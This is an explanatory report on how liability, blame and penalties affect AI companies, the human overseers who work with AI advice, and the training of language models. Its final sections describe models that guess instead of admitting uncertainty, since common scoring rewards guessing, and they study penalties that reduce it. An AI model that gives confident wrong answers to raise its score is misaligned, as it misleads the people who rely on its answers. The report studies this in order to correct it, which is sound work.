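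Companies also take a risk when they hide incidents. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened its investigation of the two companies amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. If, for example, a company expects to pay an extra €2 million in damages for reporting an incident, and €5 million if it hides the incident and is found out, hiding saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 40%, and subpoenas and whistleblowers raise that chance.

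Deleting records is also legally risky. A&O Shearman notes that English courts can draw inferences in a claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep relevant information. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence is "not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs.

Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of reporting. US federal courts generally do not accept a later safety improvement as proof that a company was negligent or its product defective, so companies can make repairs without creating that evidence against themselves. A similar rule could keep reports to a regulator out of lawsuits while letting victims obtain the underlying logs. Victims would lose the company's own account of what happened, which may be their best evidence. The rule would be worthwhile only if it led companies to report incidents they would otherwise have hidden.

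### Product changes after lawsuits

The clearest signs that liability changes products come from chatbots used by young people. In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors the same week. On 29 October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

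OpenAI also made changes after lawsuits. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls in September. Florida sued in June 2026. In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The order of events is consistent with deterrence, but the companies were under other pressure at the same time. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describe much of that pressure in 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports an investigation in June 2026.

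| Product change | Lawsuits beforehand | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | A family's suit in August | A letter on child safety from 44 attorneys general to technology companies in August, an FTC inquiry into chatbots and children in September |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, announced October 2025 | Families' suits since October 2024 | The same letter and inquiry, a Senate bill in October to ban AI companions for minors |
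| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Seven private suits in November 2025, Florida's in June 2026 | The investigation by several states, Meta's settlement of similar claims in August |

Timing alone cannot show which of these pressures mattered, or whether the companies had already planned the changes. Comparing them with similar companies that nobody sued would help, but it could understate the effect of liability, because companies also learn from lawsuits against others. Meta's $942 million settlement gave every chatbot company an idea of what losing a lawsuit might cost. Internal documents could show why a company acted, and the current lawsuits may make some of them public.

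A new safeguard does not prove that fewer people are harmed. OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading", but the states say users can easily get around some of its guardrails. Character.AI's ban exposes fewer minors to open-ended chats but does not make those chats safer for adults.

### What the state suits and the FTC probe reward

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* explains that they rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. A company can respond to a deception claim by making its product safer or by promising less. The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Other companies could decide to keep such pledges or not to make them.

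Some of the claims concern the product itself. The states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. If courts agree, a developer could no longer protect itself just by toning down its advertising. In November, California's attorney general also sued, accusing OpenAI of developing models that could put the public at risk and of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

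Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency's demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy run to 50 pages for each company. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

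That statement is weak evidence of deterrence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gives a company reason to list anything that might go wrong. The statement also doesn't show that the changes would make the models safer. Anthropic has also told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. A company that believes regulators will pursue it however it behaves gains less from behaving well.

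### Does liability discourage useful products?

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI that gives legal help, argues that liability often deters too much. Courts tend to measure care against what an industry usually does, so a new method can look careless just because it is new. The paper calls this "anti-innovation bias", a term from the legal scholars Parchomovsky and Stein. Too much deterrence may seriously harm people who cannot afford a lawyer, because without imperfect AI advice they may get no advice at all. Developers also need experience from real use to improve their systems.

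This is a good argument against holding a new product to a standard that the human alternative does not meet, but it only weakly supports removing liability altogether. De Chiara and colleagues find that without liability, the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy, and only concern for reputation makes the expert careful. Petrin adds that harm from AI usually results from failures in areas such as design, testing, warnings or supervision. Companies can improve all of these without giving up the product.

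If strict liability would keep a product off the market even though its benefits exceed its harms, a government can pay for the benefits that the developer cannot charge for, instead of leaving injured people uncompensated. In the first example, a subsidy of €150,000 a year would turn the well-funded developer's expected loss of €100,000 into a profit of €50,000. The developer would then test the program, sell it and compensate anyone it injured, and patients would keep the shorter waits.

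## How do blame and penalties change what overseers do?

A company that has to pay for an AI system's errors may pass some of the pressure on to the system's overseers. A hospital could discipline nurses who confirm a program's wrong triage level, or pay a bonus to those who catch one. Such measures change both what nurses gain by checking the program and what they risk by disagreeing with it.

### When following the AI pays

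An overseer who is more accurate than the AI may still do better by accepting its advice, because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when this happens. The overseer either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case costs effort λ whatever the result. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the overseer with probability P_H, the two options are worth, on average:

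accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Adding β to both sides leaves P_AI(γ + β) ≥ P_H(γ + β) − λ, and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the overseer is right 85% of the time, solving a case takes 1 unit of effort, and γ + β, the total at stake, is 10. The threshold is then 0.85 − 1/10 = 0.75, so the overseer will follow an AI that is right only 80% of the time. Solving the case instead would make the overseer right 5 percentage points more often, but that is worth only 0.5, less than the 1 unit of effort it takes. If the total at stake rises to 50, the same extra accuracy is worth 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.83, and the overseer rejects that AI's advice.

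The overseer in this model is neither biased nor misinformed, so a course on the weaknesses of AI would not help. Raising the stakes would lead to more checking, as long as someone discovers the errors. Suppose the hospital discovers only one wrong level in five and treats the rest as right. Stakes of 50 then have the same effect as stakes of 10, and the threshold falls back to 0.75. A hospital could therefore increase checking as much by following up more of its patients as by making its penalties several times harsher.

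In the model, the overseer knows both probabilities, but the triage nurse does not. The model also leaves out a third option, which is to look at the patient and weigh what the nurse sees against the program's level.

### When overriding is riskier than following

In the model, a wrong answer costs the same however the overseer reached it. At work, a nurse who confirmed a wrong level 4 can point to the program, while a nurse who replaced a correct level with a wrong one can point to nobody. A small extension of the model allows for this. Let β_F be the penalty for being wrong after following the AI and β_O the penalty for being wrong after overriding it, and ignore effort. Following is then at least as good as overriding when

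(1 − P_AI) / (1 − P_H) ≤ (γ + β_O) / (γ + β_F)

The left side is the AI's error rate divided by the overseer's. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 3 for a wrong override and a penalty of 1 for wrongly following, the right side is 4/2 = 2. The overseer therefore loses nothing by following an AI that errs twice as often as they do. For example, if the overseer is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, both options are worth 0.6, and following becomes the better choice if overriding takes any extra effort.

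The table applies the formula to an overseer who is right 90% of the time, with the reward still at 1.

| Penalty for a wrong override | Penalty for wrongly following | The overseer follows an AI that is right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% of the time |
| 3 | 1 | 80% of the time |
| 30 | 10 | 72% of the time |
| 1 | 3 | 95% of the time |

Multiplying both penalties by ten makes the overseer defer more, because the difference in blame then far outweighs the reward for being right. A hospital that becomes stricter without changing what it blames people for could therefore get less independent judgement. The opposite imbalance also causes errors. In the last row, the overseer overrules an AI that is right 94% of the time, although their own judgement is less accurate.

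Htin describes social workers in child welfare who face blame whether they overrule a predictive algorithm or follow it. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Blame for overruling is probably stronger for any one worker, because a child's death can be traced to a single case, whereas discrimination shows up only across many families and workers. If so, social workers have a reason to defer to the algorithm even when they suspect it is biased.

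### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose to correct overreliance with a bonus θ for every case that the overseer solves alone and gets right. The threshold for accepting the AI's advice becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The bonus exactly cancels the effect of effort when θ = λ/P_H, which is about 1.18 in the first example. A bonus that is too large does harm. With stakes of 10 and a bonus of 3, the threshold rises just above 1, so the overseer would reject advice even from an AI that never made a mistake.

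Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people in the United States, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves on another screen that no longer showed the AI's answer. The AI did better than people on ten photographs, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80.

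| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it alone | None | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
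| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers, but some people only appeared to reject them. On the photographs where the AI did better, the fixed bonus cut acceptance from 73% to 30%, yet accuracy rose from 81% to 84%. People find those photographs hard, so many participants must have clicked "solve" and then entered the answer they had just seen. Some admitted doing this for the money. The 45% in the table overstates the copying, because participants who solved the task themselves also gave the AI's answer whenever both were right.

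The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that both bonuses changed accuracy significantly, but the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. An ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 could not distinguish a difference that small from chance, or even the gain of about 7 points on the photographs where people do better. The paper's analysis gives more weight to participants whose results are more precise, and it seems to count that weight as extra data.

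People who received the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load than those without a bonus and completed fewer photographs, though the difference in photographs completed could be due to chance. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives about 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 without any bonus and 17 with the fixed one. Similarly, a nurse who judges each patient slightly better but sees fewer of them might not help patients overall.

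The experiment tested bonuses but not penalties, since nobody lost money for a wrong answer, though it does suggest what could go wrong with either. If a hospital rewarded nurses for choosing a level themselves, some would look at the program's level and enter it as their own. A targeted bonus would prevent some of this, but it would pay nurses nothing extra for questioning a wrong level when the program was confident in it.

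### Does having to explain a decision help?

Accountability can also mean having to justify decisions, with no money at stake. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some students knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They were less likely than the others to miss problems the aid had not reported, or to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted.

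*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* supports the same conclusion. In this experiment, 52 students used an automated aid to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not when the students were accountable for their performance.

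In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which relying on automated cues could lead to errors. Making the pilots accountable to the experimenters did not significantly change their performance. Licensed pilots, like nurses, already have to answer for their mistakes, so being accountable to the experimenters as well may have added little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

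In a hiring task described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, people who used an AI tool did no better when researchers stressed that the final decision was theirs. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in recruitment, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. It also describes how people who share a task with a machine unconsciously hand over some of their responsibility, as they do with colleagues. A reminder tells people that they are responsible, but it does not make them explain their decisions to anyone. Faas and colleagues' drone experiment suggests that the choices on the screen also affect how responsible people feel.

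The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability can weaken biases, leave them as they are or make them stronger. It is most likely to make people think critically about their own views if:

- they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it;
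- they do not know what their audience thinks;
- the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy;
- the audience asks how they decided and not just how things turned out; and
- they consider it legitimate for the audience to ask.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People who know what their audience wants to hear can simply say it instead of thinking the matter through, and those who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did.

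Hospitals often create both of these conditions. A nurse who knows that the manager wants short queues has an easy reason to agree with a level 4. If the manager asks for an explanation only after a patient has come to harm, the nurse will defend the decision. To encourage more careful thought, a hospital could announce at the start of each shift that a senior nurse will pick five patients at random and ask how the nurse chose each patient's level. The senior nurse would keep their own opinion of the program private.

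### Judging the decision or the result

The hospital also has to choose whether to judge nurses by how they reach a decision or only by how it turns out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, compare the two. In laboratory studies, people who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less likely to keep investing in failing choices. Judging only results may cause too much stress, and it does not show people how to improve. It also rewards luck, because with only about one wrong level per shift, a nurse who confirms everything without looking may do no worse on a given day than a careful one.

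Patil and colleagues warn that these studies make process accountability look better than it is. Most participants did not know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to think about what they could defend. Real workplaces have checklists and established practices, and people can protect themselves by following them, even when they are bad. If the hospital's checklist covers vital signs and chest pain, a nurse can complete it perfectly for the woman with the aching jaw and still choose level 4.

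The effect of accountability also depends on the kind of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three experiments that process accountability improves judgement in simple tasks, where people can consider each piece of information separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Recognising a heart attack from the combination of nausea, jaw pain and age seems closer to a complex task.

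Judging people by their results can make them do worse when they have a good rule to follow. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Patil and colleagues discuss, people rewarded for accuracy used a helpful statistical rule less because they tried to beat it, and they did worse than people with no reward. Overseers whose AI is usually more accurate than they are face a similar situation, so rewarding them for accuracy could make them overrule it too often. Holstein and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because the overseers in it know their own ability.

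The wording of a demand for an explanation may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to explain their conclusions with telling them they will have to, and cite a large body of research in which people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. A hospital that presented random reviews as a way to catch idle nurses might lose some of the reviews' benefit.

### Whom do jurors and clients blame?

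Whether blame makes overseers defer depends partly on how other people judge them. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined such judgments using about 2,000 US adults as mock jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose patient was then injured. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

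A doctor who had read these results would follow an AI that recommended standard care, and would have less reason than expected to fear unusual advice. Both results give doctors a reason to use AI, whether or not it is right about the patient.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

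| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were clearly harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct AI warning, but not clearly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake. Putting the brain-bleed figures into the formula for unequal blame, with no reward for being right, gives a ratio of 72.9/50.0, or about 1.5. A radiologist who thought only about losing a lawsuit would therefore defer to an AI that made up to about one and a half times as many errors as they did.

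However, the study covers only missed illnesses. A radiologist who sees something suspicious that the AI has not marked risks little by ordering another scan. The safest course for the radiologist is therefore to order more tests whenever they see something suspicious or the AI marks something. This would catch more illnesses but also send more healthy people for tests. Jurors assigned less blame for a missed bleed when they were told how often the AI raises false alarms, so better evidence in court could reduce the pressure to order extra tests.

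These results suggest that the program's agreement would probably do little to protect the triage nurse, who received no warning. But mock jurors decide alone, from a short description, and see only cases in which somebody was harmed and sued. The results cannot show how often real overseers face a claim, or whether overseers know how jurors think.

Clients can punish a mistake without going to court. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a term's courses with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first failed to notice an invalid course. The adviser alone, an AI that the adviser consulted, or an AI that monitored the conversation automatically always corrected the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

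People still trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to return. Having an AI visibly correct the mistake did not significantly reduce this penalty or increase trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold the human they deal with responsible, even when an AI helps to produce the result. An adviser who cares about their reputation therefore has a reason to consult the AI in private first. That could prevent mistakes, but it could also lead the adviser to adopt the AI's answer before forming their own view. The experiment used a low-stakes task and a single conversation, and it did not test an AI that gave wrong advice.

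### Defensive decisions

Overseers can also protect themselves by doing too much. In defensive medicine, for example, doctors order tests or treatment mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Frakes and Gruber measured this in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) using an exception in US law. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but family members treated there could. Soldiers could sue over care in civilian hospitals, which many had to use after some military hospitals closed.

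Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that hospital spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The government pays the damages in military hospitals, so the doctors were probably reacting to how a claim could affect their careers rather than to the cost.

The study provides real-world evidence that the threat of blame can change professionals' decisions without measurably improving results. But it did not involve AI, and it does not show that doctors would remain careful if nobody could ever sue. These doctors treated patients who could sue alongside patients who could not, and probably kept many of the same habits for both.

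A triage nurse can guard against blame by moving patients up the queue. Suppose leaving a heart attack patient at level 4 does 20 times as much harm as needlessly giving someone a more urgent level. Moving a patient up is then worthwhile if the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the hospital blames the nurse 100 times as much for a missed heart attack as for a needless upgrade, the nurse minimizes expected blame by moving up everyone whose chance is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Patients whose chance is between 1% and 5% then join the urgent queue and delay people who need to be there. Those people may also come to harm, but no record connects their wait with the nurse's decisions.

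The nurse might therefore confirm nearly every urgent level the program recommends and overrule many of the low ones. In both cases, the nurse would be choosing the mistake people are less likely to notice. A hospital could counter this by measuring delays among urgent patients as carefully as it investigates missed heart attacks.

### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have penalized lawyers for AI errors in their filings. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for what it cites. In 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted six cases invented by ChatGPT and at first stood by them. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about material invented by AI.

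Penalties ought to work unusually well for legal citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, the opposing side has every reason to check, and the blame falls on a named person who could have prevented the error. Even so, *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, notes that lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American firms, filed invented citations. Their failure shows that having a great deal to lose does not guarantee that people check. But one failure cannot show how often such checks fail, so the post goes too far in treating it as conclusive proof that human review cannot work.

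In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case because of invented citations in their filings. She reasoned that there would not be so many of these incidents if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents. But we can't tell from the number of incidents whether she is right, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI. Suppose they file 10,000 such briefs in one year and 2% contain an invented case, then file 50,000 the next year and 1% do. The number of bad briefs would rise from 200 to 500 even though the error rate had halved.

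Other factors also affect the count. Judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so they find a larger share. Many of the people in the database have no lawyer and no professional licence to lose. Models may also invent fewer cases as they improve, so a falling count would not prove that sanctions work either. A better test would check every citation in random samples of briefs from before and after some courts announced harsher penalties, and compare the change in those courts with the change in courts that did not.

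Courts could also make checking easier. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, halving the effort of a check has the same effect as doubling the stakes. Filing software that automatically looked up every citation would take almost no effort to use, and would help even people who have never heard of the fines.

### Reporting without punishment

Punishment also affects whether people admit mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. That airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

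In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of unsafe events to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The FAA does not use the reports to penalise the people who send them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that:

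- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days;
- the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident;
- it did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence; and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

This protection gives pilots one less reason to stay silent, but it is limited. The FAA can still record the violation and punish pilots who break rules deliberately.

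Because the reports are voluntary, they don't show how often pilots make mistakes. It is also hard to tell how many accidents the system has prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Its clearest benefit is that it reveals dangers that only the people who narrowly escaped them would otherwise know about.

Triage nurses could report AI errors in the same way. A nurse may confirm level 4 for a patient with jaw pain and realise an hour later that it was wrong. If the hospital disciplines nurses for every wrong confirmation, the nurse can change the level without reporting the error, and the safety lead will not learn of the program's weakness. If a prompt report protects the nurse from discipline, the nurse has less reason to hide the error, and the safety lead can bar low-urgency levels for such patients before the next one arrives. Under the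 aviation rules, the nurse would not be protected if the patient had already suffered a heart attack and lasting damage. Nurses would therefore have to report near misses, and the hospital would have to act on them, before anyone was hurt.

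## How do penalties and feedback in training change what models do?

If the nurses' reports reach the developer, the developer can retrain the triage program on the cases it got wrong, which will change what the program recommends. Training changes a model only through responses that the model has already produced and that a person or another program has scored. Discipline works differently, because a nurse who hears that the hospital has punished a colleague may become more careful before making any mistake.

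### How a score changes a model

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to the same question. The developer scores each one and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. For example, if two responses are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.5, so the right answers end up at +0.5 and the wrong ones at −0.5.

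Penalties in training can change what a model does without the model expecting or fearing them. The change remains after the scoring ends and carries over to similar questions.

Because training compares a model's responses to the same question with one another, a penalty can fail to teach anything. Suppose the developer deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, and the model gets a hard question wrong four times out of four. Every response scores −3, which is also the average, so nothing changes. If one of the four responses had been "I don't know", worth 0, the average would have been −2.25. That response would have been 2.25 points above average and the wrong ones 0.75 below, so the model would abstain more often on such questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that a penalty directly encourages abstention only if some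 responses in the group already abstain.

### Why guessing pays

Language models first learn to imitate a large collection of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that this stage produces some false statements even if the text contains none. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

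Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but the usual scoring discourages this. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

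Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that abstains when unsure scores 60, while one that always guesses scores 68 on average and ranks higher, despite giving about 32 wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. Let λ be that penalty (in Holstein and colleagues' model of overseers, the same letter stood for effort). Answering is then better than abstaining if

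*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 75%. The model that always guesses now scores 68 − 3 × 32 = −28, and the other model still scores 60. The confidence threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

Some exams, such as India's JEE, deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI tests to do the same and to state the confidence threshold in each question. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They think adding specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while most of the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

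The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how strongly they influence developers. But the same scoring is common in training too. When developers train models on problems with checkable answers, they usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) note in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

### How often do current models guess?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics. It then calculates each model's guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions the model does not answer correctly. The table gives the rates from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

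| Model | Developer | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

If two models could each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a guessing rate of 59% would give 236 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% would give 16. But a low rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model that never answered anything would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, by a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

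In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures also come from the earlier version, so they are not comparable with the ones in the table, but such a large fall suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. The rate can also go back up. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) noted the rise from 4% to 11% between Google's two models.

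Developers now have somewhat more reason to reduce guessing. The firm's main index, which ranks models on many abilities, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index simply adds the two parts, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and declines the rest would gain from a guess only if it were more than about 56% likely to be right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one of the index's nine tests.

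### Training with a penalty for errors

A deployer might try to stop a model from guessing by telling it how serious an error would be. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with 11 leading 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. They asked school mathematics, medical and advanced science questions, let the models answer "I don't know", and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

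The penalties barely changed the results. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for never answering. Some responses discussed the model's uncertainty but still gave an answer. The penalties may affect newer models more, given how much their guessing rates differ.

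Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. They first used puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, in which the solver must work out who is who. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles, once for each of six penalties, with these results on new puzzles:

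| Penalty λ | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Below 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Below 1% | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | None | Every puzzle |

With moderate penalties, the models abstained mainly on the puzzles they would have got wrong. With a penalty of λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have concluded that the penalty had ruined the model.

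The model trained with λ = 20 never recovered, although always abstaining was not the best response to that penalty. The λ = 10 model averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that never answers gets 0. The λ = 20 model probably stopped answering because nearly every answer lost points early in training, before it was good enough to gain points by answering. It then produced no right answers for the training to reinforce.

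The same method worked less neatly on harder problems from mathematics competitions, with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The small penalty worked well, removing about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true of a missed heart attack. But a triage program that abstained on 34% of 10,000 patients would leave nurses to assess about 3,400 of them without a recommendation, and the hospital would have to provide the staff.

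Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with varying penalties, stating the penalty in the prompt so that a deployer such as a hospital could use it to adjust the model's caution. The share of questions on which the model abstained varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A deployer that wants a different level of caution may therefore need a different model, which usually only the developer can supply.

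When the λ = 1 model abstained on a puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again until it answered, for up to 64 attempts in all. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but the share that was neither right nor an abstention also rose, from about 3% to 7%. A "try again" button could therefore undo part of what the penalty achieved. Sending the question to a person with time to answer it would make better use of the abstention.

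### Checking answers separately

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B on quiz questions. They told the model to answer only if it was at least 65% or 85% confident, and set the penalty for errors to match the threshold.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
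|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold, no extra training | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Separately trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model abstain far more often, but it did not clearly beat the simple filter. None of the variations Terven and colleagues tried reliably improved the results. The checker answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. These experiments used short training runs on one model, so they do not contradict Mohamadi and colleagues' results.

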